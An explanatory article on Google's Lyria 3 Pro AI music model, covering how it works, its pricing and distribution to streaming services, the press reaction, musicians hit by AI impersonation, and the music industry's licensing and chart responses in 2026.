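# How the music world reacted to Google's Lyria 3 Pro as AI songs filled streaming services

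## What did Google release in March 2026, and how does a generated song reach a streaming service?

Google released Lyria 3 Pro, an AI music generation model, on 25 March 2026. A user describes a song in a sentence or two, or supplies an image, and gets back a recording of up to three minutes, often with a synthetic singer and lyrics over the accompaniment. Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, develops the Lyria models, the first of which came out in 2023.

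Google's main rivals in this market are two start-ups, Suno and Udio, whose websites already let people make songs from a prompt. Google's advantage was the number of people it could reach. *Gemini's Music Generator*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch about an earlier Lyria launch in February, lists more than 750 million users for Gemini, Google's chatbot app, against around two million paying subscribers for Suno and around 3.3 million monthly users for Udio. Those figures measure different things, and most people presumably open Gemini for reasons unrelated to music, so its user count indicates how many people could try Lyria rather than how many did.

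The release came while streaming services were reporting tens of thousands of AI-generated uploads a day. People usually worry about fully AI-generated tracks, whose audio comes entirely from a model. Musicians also use these models for part of their work. The producer Yung Spielburg, for example, used Lyria while composing the score for a Google DeepMind short film, *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*.

### How the model turns noise into music

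*Lyria 3* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card (a short public summary of a model), describes the architecture in one line as latent diffusion "applied to temporal audio latents". Three minutes of stereo sound at 44,100 samples a second comes to nearly 16 million numbers, which are hard for a model to generate directly. A latent diffusion system therefore uses one network to compress audio into a much shorter sequence of numbers, called latents, with each group representing a brief slice of time. A matching decoder turns latents back into sound. During training, engineers add random noise to the latents of real recordings, sometimes a little and sometimes enough to make them unrecognisable. A second network learns to estimate that noise, guided by a text caption of the recording. To make a new song, the system starts from pure noise. The second network estimates which part does not belong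 in a recording that fits the user's prompt, and the system removes some of that part, repeating the process over many steps. The result resembles the latents of real music, and the decoder converts it into a waveform.

That is how such systems work in general, but Google has not published the details of its own, such as the size of the model or the number of steps. It has outlined the training, in which its engineers first used audio with text captions at different levels of detail, after removing duplicates and filtering for safety and quality. They then used supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", where the critic is presumably another model. The card names no dataset, and Google describes the music only as material that it and YouTube have a right to use.

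Google DeepMind compared Lyria 3 with several music generation models and reported that it had better audio fidelity and followed prompts more closely than its predecessor, Lyria 2. It published no scores and named no competitor, so readers can't use the model card to judge whether Lyria sounds better than Suno. The card also covers later versions, including Pro, but includes no explanation of how Google went from short clips to whole songs.

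### From 30 seconds to three minutes

Google introduced Lyria 3 on 18 February 2026 as a bit of fun. Adults could describe a song in the Gemini app, or upload a photo or video, and receive cover art and a 30-second track with lyrics in one of eight languages. One suggested prompt was a comical R&B slow jam about a sock finding its match. The product managers Yawili and Hamed Torres (2026) wrote in *A new way to express yourself* that the goal "isn't to create a musical masterpiece". Google also gave YouTube creators access to the model through Dream Track, a tool that makes soundtracks for the site's short videos.

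Lyria 3 Pro came out five weeks after Lyria 3 and raised the maximum length from 30 seconds to three minutes, about the length of an ordinary pop single. The increase matters for streaming because Spotify counts a play as a stream only after 30 seconds, so a listener would have to hear a Lyria 3 clip to the end for the play to count.

The other change was that Pro users can specify a song's structure in detail, including its intro, verses, choruses and bridge. Google's developer guide, *Generate music with Lyria 3*, includes one example that puts the user's own lyrics under section tags. Another sets out the song by time, with ten seconds of soft beat and vinyl crackle, then a verse over electric piano, then a full band for the chorus at 30 seconds. Developers can also add up to ten images to set the mood. Google's *Build with Lyria 3, our newest music generation model* introduced a "composer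 mode" for people who would rather not write all this out. It lets them build the song section by section and set the timing and intensity of each.

A user can influence a song's length but not set it exactly, and the same prompt can give different results each time. Developers also could not revise a finished song through follow-up prompts, so someone who disliked the second verse had to generate another song.

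### Where Google offered it, and at what price

In Google's *Lyria 3 Pro*, the launch post, the company listed five places to use the new model:

- the Gemini app, starting with paying subscribers;
- Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, where the post suggested uses such as game soundtracks;
- Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, through which developers can build the model into their own software;
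- Google Vids, a video-making app, for business customers and for subscribers to the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans;
- ProducerAI, a songwriting tool that Google had acquired in February, for both free and paying users.

The last of these means that Pro was never limited to paying customers. ProducerAI also let users work on a song over several rounds, which the API did not.

Google charges developers $0.08 for a full song and $0.04 for a 30-second clip, with no free tier. A thousand songs cost $80, though Google limits how fast a developer can send requests. The terms in Google Cloud's *Lyria 3* (2026), the reference page for business customers, allow them to use the preview version commercially and pass its output to third parties.

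Google set daily limits in the Gemini app and loosened them within weeks. The launch figures below come from 9to5Google's *Gemini app now lets you create 3-minute songs with Lyria 3 Pro*, and the later ones come from Google's help pages.

| Gemini plan | Full songs a day at launch (9to5Google) | Full songs a day, later (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| No subscription | none | 5 |
| AI Plus | 10 | 10 |
| AI Pro | 20 | 20 |
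| AI Ultra | 50 | 100 |

The AI Plus figure may not have applied at launch. Google's notice of 25 March, *Create longer musical tracks in the Gemini app with Lyria 3 Pro* (2026), lists only AI Pro and AI Ultra among the consumer plans. Google added AI Plus on 9 April in *Expanding access to longer musical tracks in the Gemini app* (2026), so those subscribers may have waited two weeks. Jetstream (2026) reported that people without a subscription also got their five songs a day on 9 April. Google limits work accounts to between 5 and 50 full songs a day, depending on the edition.

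From 17 May 2026, Google gave adults with personal accounts limits based on computing power instead of fixed daily counts. These limits refresh every five hours up to a weekly maximum. Music draws on the same allowance as images, video and long research tasks, so the number of songs a person can make now depends on what else they ask Gemini to do.

Even the earlier limits allowed more songs than a working musician would usually make. An Ultra subscriber who used the full allowance of 100 songs a day would have 3,000 after 30 days. Few people would want that many, but for anyone trying to fill a streaming catalogue, the cost of making the songs would have been a minor obstacle.

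### From prompt to Spotify or Deezer

One of Google's sample prompts for Lyria 3 Pro is for an upbeat pop song about a summer road trip, in G major at 120 beats per minute, with acoustic guitar and vocal harmonies. When someone submits it, Google first runs filters that block requests for a specific artist's voice or for copyrighted lyrics. A prompt that names an artist may still get through, because Google's stated policy is to treat the name as broad inspiration and produce something in a similar style.

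If the prompt passes, an internal rewriter interprets it, and the system plans the song's sections before generating audio. Google then runs a second check, comparing the output with existing content. Yawili and Hamed Torres conceded in February that the company's approach "might not be foolproof" and invited people to report songs that infringe their rights. Google also embeds SynthID, its inaudible watermark, in every track.

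The user now has an ordinary audio file that Google no longer controls. The API returns an MP3 by default, and Pro users can ask for a WAV, the uncompressed format that studios often use. According to RouteNote's *Google now lets you generate AI music within Gemini app* (2026), the Gemini app offers either an MP3 or an MP4 video that shows the cover art.

Independent musicians cannot normally upload songs directly to Spotify or Deezer. They use a distributor such as DistroKid or TuneCore, which delivers recordings to streaming services for a fee or a share of the royalties. RouteNote, another distributor, ends its blog post about Gemini's new music feature with an advert for delivery to all major streaming platforms. The person with the road-trip song opens an account with a distributor, uploads the file, enters a title and an artist name, adds cover art and declares that they hold the rights.

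At this point, the distributor mostly checks ownership. Distributors commonly compare new audio with databases of existing recordings, which catches people who upload someone else's song. A newly generated song should match nothing in these databases, so it will usually get through unless the distributor also asks about AI or runs an AI-music detector, software that estimates from the audio alone whether a model made a track. Rules on this vary by distributor.

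The streaming service makes the final check. Deezer runs its own detector on incoming music. Spotify's policy, announced in September 2025, relied instead on spam filters, rules against impersonation, and credits in which artists and their distributors disclose how they used AI. The same file can therefore carry a warning label on one service and appear without one on another.

Once the song is live, it can earn money. Most services pay pro rata, which means they pool their royalty money and divide it according to each recording's share of all paid streams. The road-trip song draws on the same pool as every human recording on the service, so each paid stream it gains slightly reduces every other recording's share.

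### Lyria 3.5

Lyria 3 Pro was Google's newest music model for about four months. On 29 July 2026, Google (2026) launched Lyria 3.5 in Flow Music, its platform for making songs with AI. The company promised more natural melodies, better lyrics, more expressive singing with clearer pronunciation, and easier control over tempo and duration. Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out, Suno* presented Google as a challenger to the market's best-known start-up.

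On 3 September, Google began describing the Lyria 3 models as the previous generation in its developer documentation, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to those pages. The next day, Google opened Lyria 3.5 to every Gemini user, on the web and on phones. Google's *Create your best tracks yet with Lyria 3.5 in Gemini* (2026) advertised better sound and templates for background music and birthday songs. Users can now pick a genre from a menu and choose between a vocal and an instrumental track, so they need to write even less than before.

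The maximum length is still three minutes, according to *Lyria 3.5*, the Gemini app's current music page. Developers still pay $0.08 for a full song, according to Tech Dev Notes, and Google still directs them to the older Lyria 3 model for 30-second clips. The filters against artists' voices and copyrighted lyrics also carried over. Developers still can't edit a song and have to generate a new one if they want changes, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google brings its Lyria 3.5 music model to every Gemini user*.

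## What did the press and commentators say about Lyria 3 Pro?

Most of the press treated Lyria 3 Pro as a product update. In a sample of a dozen launch articles, the writers mainly summarised Google's announcement, and some added a sentence or two of doubt. Four of the articles were clearly critical. Only Powell (2026), in *Who Is AI Music For?*, devoted a whole essay to what the model produces. The rest of the direct reaction was a handful of short pieces. Several of the critics were objecting to AI music in general, and would presumably have written much the same about a new version of Suno.

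### "Slop" and the flood of uploads

The bluntest news report was Engadget's *Google's Lyria 3 Pro can now generate AI music (slop)*. "Slop" is critics' word for mass-produced, low-effort AI content, and the article's subheading was "Yay?" Most of the article summarized the new features. At the end, Engadget questioned whether anyone needed another AI music tool, citing the around 50,000 AI-generated tracks that reach Spotify every day and the 75 million that Spotify had to delete the year before.

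The first number may belong to a different service, since ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands* (2026) attributes a count of more than 50,000 AI tracks a day to Deezer. Either way, the tracks in these figures came from other tools. People could already fill Spotify with songs generated by Suno or Udio, so Google's launch would increase the number of AI songs only if it drew in new people or made songs cheaper to generate. Both are plausible, given how many people use Gemini, but Engadget didn't argue either point or describe how the songs sounded.

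The Verge made a similar joke in the news-feed version of *Google Lyria 3 Pro makes longer AI songs* (2026). The caption under Google's logo read "Six times the slop", a reference to the increase in song length from 30 seconds to three minutes. The report itself, by Terrence O'Brien, was serious. He thought the extra length would matter most to users of ProducerAI, which competes directly with Suno. His one reservation was that a tool for making full songs was likely to raise concerns about impersonation and copyright.

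Two music outlets raised the worry about volume more mildly. In *Google doubles down on AI music creation with Lyria 3 Pro*, the distributor RouteNote expected more AI-generated content to enter the market, along with more questions about competition, rights and ownership. Music In Africa's *Google unveils Lyria 3 Pro with extended AI music generation capabilities* was neutral until its last sentence, which mentioned concerns about low-quality uploads flooding music catalogues. Neither outlet estimated how much of the new material would come from Google.

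### Incomes, jingles and background tracks

The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, went further and connected the flood to musicians' earnings. The subheading of The News International's *AI music tools surge as industry faces shift in creation* promised "new studies" showing that AI music was flooding streaming platforms and affecting artists' income. The article offered three main pieces of evidence:

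- a survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, in which listeners could not tell AI music from human music in 97% of tests;
- a survey by PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters, in which nearly 80% of musicians feared that AI music could affect their income;
- an American fraud case, in which a man used AI to make thousands of songs and collected millions in royalties from fake streams.

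The first survey covered what listeners can hear, and the second covered what musicians expect to happen. Neither measured anyone's income. The fraud case comes closer to showing lost income, because the money would otherwise have gone to real artists, but the man took it by faking plays as well as songs. Google's launch prompted The News International's article, but the article was about AI music in general and mentioned Lyria 3 Pro only as an example of how far the technology had come.

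On launch day, Martin Filipov argued in Notebookcheck's *Google’s new music AI here to steal more jobs* that Lyria 3 Pro reduces the creative input a song requires. He added that Google had put the model in Vertex AI and Google Vids, which companies use, so a company could make its own soundtrack for an advert or a game without paying an artist. He thought musicians might protest but corporations might love the model.

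He also compared the model with the AI that musicians already had. Recording software such as FL Studio had used AI for a few years to suggest chords or split a finished recording into separate parts. Filipov saw those features as a "helper" and Lyria 3 Pro as an "architect", because it makes the whole song.

The headline was stronger than the article, in which companies would only "potentially" avoid paying artists. Notebookcheck named no company that had done so and did not estimate how much work was at risk. Filipov also wondered whether Lyria 3 Pro would last, since OpenAI had decided hours earlier to shut down Sora, its AI video generator. Google went on to release Lyria 3.5 in July.

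In *Watch out Epidemic Sound*, the trade publication Music Business Worldwide presented Lyria 3 Pro as a possible alternative to companies that sell production music, which is made to be licensed as background for videos, adverts, games and broadcasts. Epidemic Sound is one of the best known of these companies. The comparison seems to have been the publication's own, but it matched how Google promoted the model. Google had suggested making "personalized tracks for vlogs, podcasts or tutorial videos" and also aimed the model at businesses that need "on-demand audio at scale".

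This criticism was better supported than the complaints about slop, because Google was advertising the use that would compete with human musicians. Someone who generates a backing track for a tutorial has little reason to license one. The threat exists even if nobody loves the song, since viewers rarely choose a tutorial's soundtrack. However, "watch out" is a somewhat routine phrase for Music Business Worldwide, which used it again in July when it warned Suno about Lyria 3.5.

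### Powell's argument that few people will listen

Aaron Ross Powell writes about politics, culture and philosophy, and co-hosts a podcast about liberalism. He published his essay on 26 March, the day after the launch. Unlike most of the critics, he wrote about the songs themselves. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Lyria 3 Pro makes competent songs. The instruments and voices sound right, the song has a structure, and the lyrics mostly make sense. Someone who heard one in a coffee shop probably wouldn't notice.
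2. The songs are typical of a genre without having any particular artist's take on it. Ask Gemini for ska punk, a mixture of punk rock and Jamaican ska, and it produces the sort of thing an unnamed band plays in the background of a college party film. It won't produce a song by Mustard Plug or the Suicide Machines, two real ska punk bands.
3. People tend to listen either to discover something new or to hear again what they already love.
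4. A generated song does neither job. It isn't new in any interesting sense, because it resembles what already exists. It isn't familiar either, because it is never the actual song that the listener knows by heart.
5. So not many people will willingly listen to much AI music, unless the models become dramatically better at producing novelty. Powell thought that might never happen.

The second step of the argument combines a limit of the model with a decision by Google. Gemini's failure to produce a song that sounds like Mustard Plug is partly deliberate, because Google's policy is to avoid mimicking artists. A looser policy might give more distinctive results, but the rest of the argument would still apply, because a convincing imitation of Mustard Plug would be neither a new band nor one of the old records.

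The third step has less support. Powell said he was drawing on his own experience of how people listen, and he cited no research. Many listeners do seem to want "more of the same" from a genre, and he conceded that the model can provide it, but he didn't think they would grow attached to any of the results.

At least one AI-generated song has found a large audience. Released in Sweden in 2026, it passed five million Spotify streams within a few weeks and reached the top of the Swedish Top 50, according to ArtistDirect. That doesn't necessarily contradict Powell's prediction, which was about what Gemini makes from a short prompt. ArtistDirect didn't report which model made the song or how much work people put into it afterwards. Most AI songs could also still have hardly any listeners.

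### The reply from background music

People also put music on while they work or cook and pay it little attention. If they do much of their listening this way, a song that nobody notices could do very well. Powell anticipated this objection and described background listening as a possible third kind. He granted that AI music could serve it, but said it could do so no better than the recordings musicians have already made. He also thought human music has a larger potential audience, because a song that was once new can serve all three kinds of listening.

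This is a good answer when people choose their own music. Someone with a Spotify subscription already has a vast catalogue of human recordings at a fixed price. A generated song saves them no money, so they have enough reason to ignore it if it is no better than those recordings.

The answer is weaker when someone else chooses the music. Powell's examples include a coffee shop customer and a person who hears a song "snuck into a Spotify mix", neither of whom picked the song. Whoever did pick it may care mainly about price and permission. A video maker who wants a Mustard Plug recording has to get a licence from its owners, while a developer can generate a Lyria song for $0.08. For such a buyer, the generated song only has to be about as good as the human one, and Powell accepted that most people wouldn't notice the difference.

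His point about the larger audience also applies best to songs that people know. Probably no one was ever thrilled to discover an anonymous piano piece on a study playlist, or played it for comfort. It serves one mode of listening, as a generated piece would, and AI could most easily replace recordings of this kind.

Powell's prediction therefore seems much more likely to hold for music that people seek out than for music they merely hear. He said "willingly", so he could be right even if people hear a lot of AI music. The size of the exception depends on how much listening happens in the background, and he gave no figure for that. Google evidently sees a market for background music, since it now suggests using Lyria 3.5 to make tracks for "a bit of focus", as well as for special occasions and group chats.

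The last two uses fit none of Powell's modes. A birthday song about a friend appeals because it's about the friend, so it doesn't need to be original or already familiar. Such songs could give people a reason to use Lyria without creating much of an audience on Spotify.

### Reports that took no side

The rest of the launch coverage was neutral or mildly favourable. Android Authority's *Gemini can now turn your musical ideas into 3-minute songs* explained the daily limits and praised the model's "smarter music knowledge", meaning its ability to follow detailed instructions for each part of a song. *Google's AI music tool lets you generate three-minute songs*, by Dedezade in the gadget magazine Stuff, welcomed the extra control and pointed out that the longer songs required a paid plan. 9to5Google also focused on features and limits.

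The Decoder's *Google launches AI music generator Lyria 3 Pro* gave the most favourable judgement of quality in a news report, though only indirectly. It called Suno the only other high-quality AI music generator on the market, which places Google in the top two and leaves out Udio. The Decoder described no listening test behind the ranking.

None of the news reports in the sample described a song that the reporter had made with Lyria 3 Pro. Powell came closest to a review, but he gave only general impressions and one genre as an example. The only musician whose praise appeared in the coverage was the DJ and producer François K, who called the progress on Lyria 3 "incredible", especially its fidelity and musicality. He had been working with Google's team on a song, so he was hardly an independent reviewer. He also told Google that he never uses such tools as a one-click way to make music.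 He uses them to refine his own ideas, which isn't the use that worried Engadget.

Reporters also gave different accounts of what Google had said about its training data. The company had said that its terms of service, partner agreements and applicable law gave it the right to use the music. Notebookcheck shortened this to "licensed data", and Music In Africa listed licensed datasets among the sources. Both versions sound more reassuring than Google's statement, which relies on more than licences. The Decoder noted that Google wouldn't share further details, and Music Business Worldwide remarked on the company's careful wording.

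### How the February launch compared

Lyria 3 made only 30-second clips when it came out in February, but it prompted at least as much argument as Pro did a month later. It also got a hands-on test, which Pro did not.

Beth Simpson's MusicRadar article, *A fun, unique way to express yourself*, focused on the training data. Google had given a Billboard journalist the same stock statement about its right to use the music, and Simpson quoted a commenter on X who thought the statement sounded like "intentional misdirection". She also noted that Google was presenting the product in "almost frivolous terms". By March the company had added a more commercial pitch, inviting businesses and creators to "scale" their production. That may be one reason the trade press began to write about Epidemic Sound.

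Fear for professional musicians had already appeared on 19 February, the day after the launch, when The Next Web's opinion essay *Google’s new music tool, Lyria 3 is here* (2026) described the product as a "devaluation of craft". The writer worried mainly that Google would make it seem normal to think of songwriting as typing a description into a chatbot. Companies that need music for adverts and social media posts would then settle for something adequate, and a songwriter's skill would become optional. In what the essay called "obsolescence by trivialisation", professionals would still exist, but the platforms that reward quick, disposable content would need them less.

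Much of the essay relied on the idea that good songs come from pain and experience, which a model doesn't have. That may be true of how people write songs, but listeners may not hear the difference or care. The economic argument, which is close to the one Notebookcheck made in March, is stronger because it depends only on buyers accepting adequate music.

The Next Web's writer nevertheless thought that Lyria 3 sounded fun for casual use and that the 30-second limit was a good idea because it avoided deeper quarrels about training data and imitation. A short limit may reduce the chance of producing a recognisable copy of someone's song, but it can't do much about training, because the developer has already used the recordings before anyone generates a clip. Google soon raised the limit, which led naturally to O'Brien's reservation about longer songs.

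Elton Jones actually tested the February model, in Tom's Guide's *I made 3 songs with Gemini’s Lyria 3*. The results were uneven:

| What Jones asked for | Jones's verdict |
|---|---|
| A grumbling hip-hop song about a snowstorm in New York, with an old-fashioned beat | "Quite bad": a decent beat, but the rapping was embarrassing |
| A rock song about meeting the wrestler Jake "The Snake" Roberts, with a photo of the two of them | Corny lyrics, but enjoyable, and better after several plays |
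| A house track with the atmosphere of a huge music festival | Respectable but generic, like songs heard in clubs and adverts |

The house track supports Powell's complaint that the songs are generic. The rock song is a small counterexample, because Jones came to like it through repeated listening, which Powell thought wouldn't happen. But it was about one of Jones's favourite memories, and a stranger might have played it only once. Tom's Guide concluded that the tool might suit YouTubers who wanted copyright-free music, the same prospect that alarmed people who sell production music. Three clips are too few to judge the model by, and the test can't show whether Pro can keep a song coherent for three minutes.

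### How the September launch compared

When Google brought Lyria 3.5 to Gemini on 4 September, much of the coverage was again routine. McNeal (2026), in *Gemini hands Lyria 3.5 the mic*, listed the new templates and the choice between short and long tracks. The News International's *Google launches Lyria 3.5* (2026) opened by calling the release "a significant move" and highlighted the more expressive vocals, although the newspaper had warned about musicians' incomes when it covered the March launch. Constantin added a new legal angle, a Munich court's ruling against Suno on 31 July. Google's filters against artists' voices and copyrighted lyrics targeted conduct similar to that at issue in the case.

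The harshest article about any of the three launches came from Poland. On 7 September, iMagazine's editorial team published *Fabryka muzycznego spamu* (2026), or "music spam factory". They argued that Lyria was no use to serious musicians because it delivers a finished file, with no control over the separate instruments or the mix. They saw it as an industrial machine for making free background music for short videos, and a direct competitor to paid stock music libraries. They also raised the complaint about volume, arguing that Google was giving spammers a tool for wholesale production when Deezer was already reporting that 44% of its daily uploads came from AI generators.

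iMagazine's editorial overstated some of this. Developers can at least specify in advance when particular instruments enter, as Constantin reported. Google had also been selling full songs to developers at the same price since March, so the September release didn't create the bulk supply that iMagazine described, though it did make a better model available to every Gemini user. Still, the editorial was aimed at Google much more directly than Engadget's article had been, because it described what Google was selling and to whom.

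iMagazine also pointed out an awkward conflict within Google, which supplies AI music and runs a streaming service of its own, YouTube Music. The editors expected the company to spend millions filtering out the kind of material it was helping people to make. They regarded the SynthID watermark mostly as an alibi, a way for Google to protect itself against claims from the record industry. It may have a practical use here as well, since Google can look for its own watermark in songs uploaded to YouTube Music, which it can't do with songs from Suno.

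## How did musicians and music companies respond?

Few musicians commented on Lyria. More talked about AI music in general that spring, and their main complaint was impersonation. Music companies were mostly concerned with licences, and hardly any mentioned Google's model.

### The musicians Google presented

Google has promoted Lyria with the help of François K, Yung Spielburg and Wyclef Jean. All three had collaborated with the company, which did not disclose the financial terms. None of them appears to have used Lyria to make a whole song from a single prompt.

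Of the three, only François K commented on Lyria 3 itself, and Music In Africa reported that he had worked with Google on its development. His remark about avoiding "one-button-click" prompting was about generative AI tools in general, which he called a versatile part of his "arsenal". Google said he had used Lyria to create a "soon-to-be-released song" through an iterative process, presumably by generating something, changing it and trying again. There was no obvious sign of the song by December 2026, so listeners can't judge how much the model contributed.

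Spielburg, a Grammy-winning producer, used Lyria on his score for Google DeepMind's short film. Sundance Institute's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, the notice for a screening and discussion with Spielburg and director Connie He, explains that animators and DeepMind researchers built custom AI models for the film and used them to turn hand-crafted art and music into "living paintings". Google DeepMind's *Lyria*, the model's product page, credits Spielburg with timbres (the qualities that make a violin sound different from a trumpet) that are "technically impossible to manifest by any other means". That can't be literally true, because a digital recording is a list of numbers that other software could also output. Spielburg may well not have found those sounds without Lyria, but the claim is Google's, and the page doesn't quote him.

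Wyclef Jean, of the hip-hop group the Fugees, has the longest public association with Google's music tools. In 2024 he helped the company present Music AI Sandbox, a set of studio tools built around models like Lyria. Music Business Worldwide's *Google unveils 'Music AI Sandbox' with the help of Wyclef Jean* quotes him saying that the tools let people move "at light speed". He later used them in sessions that included his single "Back from Abu Dhabi". *Synthesis*, a newsletter article by zinstrel, stressed that he did so within a traditional recording process and called the work an ongoing collaboration, not a publicity stunt. The work could be both, since the article drew on an official video. Google says that lessons from the Sandbox helped shape Lyria 3, but it has published no comment from Jean on Lyria 3 Pro.

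These examples are reasonable evidence that experienced producers can find a use for Lyria, but much weaker evidence about what happens when millions of people can generate finished songs, which is what worried the critics.

### Cork and Ormella

Two British singer-songwriters had a much worse experience with AI music. Chow (2026) interviewed both for *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming—and Musicians Are Fighting Back*, which *TIME* published on 27 March, two days after Google released Lyria 3 Pro.

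In late February, Benedict Cork posted a clip of himself playing part of a new song, "Something Kinda Strange". The clip had more than 100,000 plays on TikTok when people began messaging him about the song's release, which puzzled him because he hadn't finished writing it. Someone had run the clip through an AI music generator and put the result on streaming services under the name Eduardo Arguelles. The AI version had full instrumentation, backing vocals, a second verse and a bridge. Cork told Chow that he was amused at first, then impressed, and then "a little more angry". He got the AI version removed after a few days.

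He also admitted that he wished he had written some of the new lyrics. This is slight evidence that generated songs aren't always generic, although the model had Cork's melody and idea to build on.

Ormella, an indie folk singer with 83,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, released a live EP (a short album) in January. She recorded it in her living room because she wanted to make something "ungenerated". A few days later, an AI song appeared on her Spotify profile, and Spotify notified her keenest fans of the release. Some of them wrote to ask whether it was her. The song had about a thousand plays on its first day, worth only a few dollars, but Ormella said the same recording had also appeared on another singer-songwriter's pages with a different title and cover. Someone who repeats this across enough profiles could make a worthwhile sum.

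Chow's article doesn't mention Lyria or identify which generator anyone used, and both songs appeared before Lyria 3 Pro existed. The February version of Lyria had a 30-second limit, so it is an unlikely source for Cork's extra verse and bridge.

The two cases also have different causes. Cork's imitator needed a model that could turn a fragment into a plausible song. Ormella's problem came mainly from weak identity checks, since distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore did little to confirm that an upload came from the artist named on it. A fraudster could also have put a human recording on her profile, but AI makes the songs easier to produce. Chow reported that scammers favour dormant artists and those with fairly small but devoted followings. AI songs had appeared on the pages of the producer SOPHIE, who died in 2021, and of the disbanded group Uncle Tupelo. Three days before the article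 came out, Spotify introduced Artist Profile Protection, an optional tool that lets artists review releases before they go live.

Cork and Ormella disagree about AI itself. Cork uses it in his daily life and thinks it's amazing. Ormella never uses it in her music and wants streaming services to penalise AI songs. Other musicians have embraced AI, including the producer Timbaland, who uses it as a collaborator, and Telisha Jones, who created an AI singer called Xania Monet.

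### What "nearly 80%" of musicians said

According to PRS for Music's *More creators now worried about AI music competing with human created music*, 79% of survey respondents were worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music, and 76% agreed that AI could negatively affect their livelihoods. The News International combined these two results into one figure in its launch coverage.

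PRS described its question about livelihoods in two ways and doesn't seem to have published the questionnaire, so the exact wording is uncertain. The press release refers to "their" livelihoods, meaning the respondents' own. Harteam Moore's article in PRS's magazine, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (2026), refers to "creators' livelihoods". Someone who thinks their own work is safe might still agree with the second version.

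More than 2,630 PRS members took part. MusicRadar's *It is clear why creators are concerned* dates the interviews to September 2025, about five months before Lyria 3 came out, and PRS published the results on 29 January 2026. A sample of about 1.5% of PRS's more than 180,000 members would be large enough if PRS chose them at random, but its summaries don't explain how it chose them, and members who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. PRS had asked about competition in August 2023, when the figure was 74%, so most of the worry was there well before Google's launch.

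The survey measured songwriters' worry about AI, not their losses from it, so even a songwriter earning more than ever could agree that AI has the "potential" to do harm. In the same press release, PRS reported collecting a record £1.15 billion in 2024. The fear could still be justified, because the total can rise while some members lose work.

Complete Music Update's *UK government needs to urgently address creator concerns over AI* (2026) reported that PRS and the ISM, a professional body for British musicians, published studies at about the same time to put pressure on ministers who were preparing plans for AI and copyright. The ISM found that 73% of the musicians it surveyed saw unregulated generative AI as a threat. In the PRS survey, agreement was higher on policy than on competition, with 93% wanting compensation when AI companies use creators' music and 92% wanting AI tools to be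 transparent about how they generate music. By March the government had dropped a proposal to let AI companies use copyrighted works without permission.

### Sony's 135,000 removal requests

On 18 March 2026, a week before the Lyria 3 Pro launch, Sony Music's digital president, Dennis Kooker, announced that the company had asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 songs. Sony said fraudsters had made the songs with AI and were impersonating its artists, including Beyoncé, Queen and Harry Styles.

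News reports differ on how long Sony Music took to request the removal of more than 135,000 deepfakes. Music Week's *Sony Music has requested takedowns of more than 135,000 generative AI deepfakes* places all of them in the previous 12 months. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music has targeted 135,000+ deepfakes of its artists' music for removal* gives roughly 60,000 since March 2025, on top of the about 75,000 that Sony had reported by then. The second account is more likely to be right because its two numbers add up to 135,000.

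In one year, Sony requested the removal of 60,000 songs that impersonated its artists. Deezer was receiving about that many fully AI-generated tracks every day, so impersonations are a small part of AI music. The true number of impersonations is presumably much higher than Sony's count, because Sony believes it has found only a fraction of them and the count leaves out artists signed to other companies. Some of the requests may not have led to removals, and Sony didn't identify the models behind the songs.

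Kooker called the fakes "demand-driven" because they are at their worst when an artist is promoting new music. Cork's imitator did much the same on a smaller scale by copying a clip that was already popular. In both cases, the impersonator tries to collect some of the plays from an audience the artist attracted.

### Believe blocks Suno and offers Lyria

In the same remarks, Kooker said Sony was also creating "ethical AI partnerships" to bring its artists new income. Believe, a French company that distributes and promotes independent artists and owns TuneCore, similarly announced a block on many AI tracks in late April 2026 and a partnership with Google about a week later.

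Denis Ladegaillerie, Believe's founder and chief executive, explained the block in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*. He said both companies would automatically refuse any track made partly or fully on "pirate studios", his term for AI services without licences from the music industry. He counted Suno among them. Believe used AI-music detectors that he said were 99% reliable and could identify which model had made a track. Believe had also just signed licensing deals with the AI companies ElevenLabs and Udio.

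Google's deal with Believe followed on 6 May. Forsgren (2026) announced in *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* that Believe would offer the songwriting tool Flow Music to its own artists and TuneCore's. The tool, formerly called ProducerAI, then ran on Lyria 3 Pro. Forsgren suggested that artists use it to work on lyrics, try out melodies or create new instruments. Believe and TuneCore would also choose a group of artists and producers to meet Google's product team every week. Google claims no ownership of the original content people make with Flow Music.

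It's unclear whether Lyria meets Believe's standard. Ladegaillerie had said that what matters is whether a company trained its model on properly licensed music, but Google claims a right to its training material that doesn't rest on licences alone. Music Business Worldwide's *Believe partners with Google to offer AI music creation tool Flow Music* noted that Google's wording on this had come under scrutiny, since independent musicians had sued Google in March over Lyria 3's training. Believe may have had private assurances, or it may regard Google's agreements with rights holders as sufficient. Forsgren's announcement repeated Google's usual wording and didn't explain how Believe had satisfied itself that Lyria met its standard.

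By September, Believe had also reached an agreement with Suno. Believe (2026) announced that songs made with Suno's new model would be eligible for distribution, and that Believe and TuneCore artists who agreed to let Suno use their music would be paid. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) called this a reversal. It was at least a partial one, although Ladegaillerie had said in April only that Suno was unlikely to get licences for models it had already trained. Suno told Axios that it had built the new model from the ground up, using licensed Warner music and data from its own users. But it had also carried over technical lessons and knowledge of users' preferences from the earlier models.

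### The labels' proposal for the charts

On 29 July 2026, the day Google launched Lyria 3.5, eleven music companies proposed rules to keep fully AI-generated tracks out of official charts. The timing looks like a coincidence. The group included all three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner), as well as Believe, BMG and HYBE. Their proposal, which Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules* sets out in full, would still let musicians use AI, but only if the recording met six conditions:

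- any generative AI service involved is authorised and lawful;
- the recording is "substantially human made";
- it raises no concerns about manipulated streams or chart positions;
- it complies with the law, including copyright and people's rights over their own voice and likeness;
- its release doesn't break the AI service's own terms;
- listeners can see that the artist used AI.

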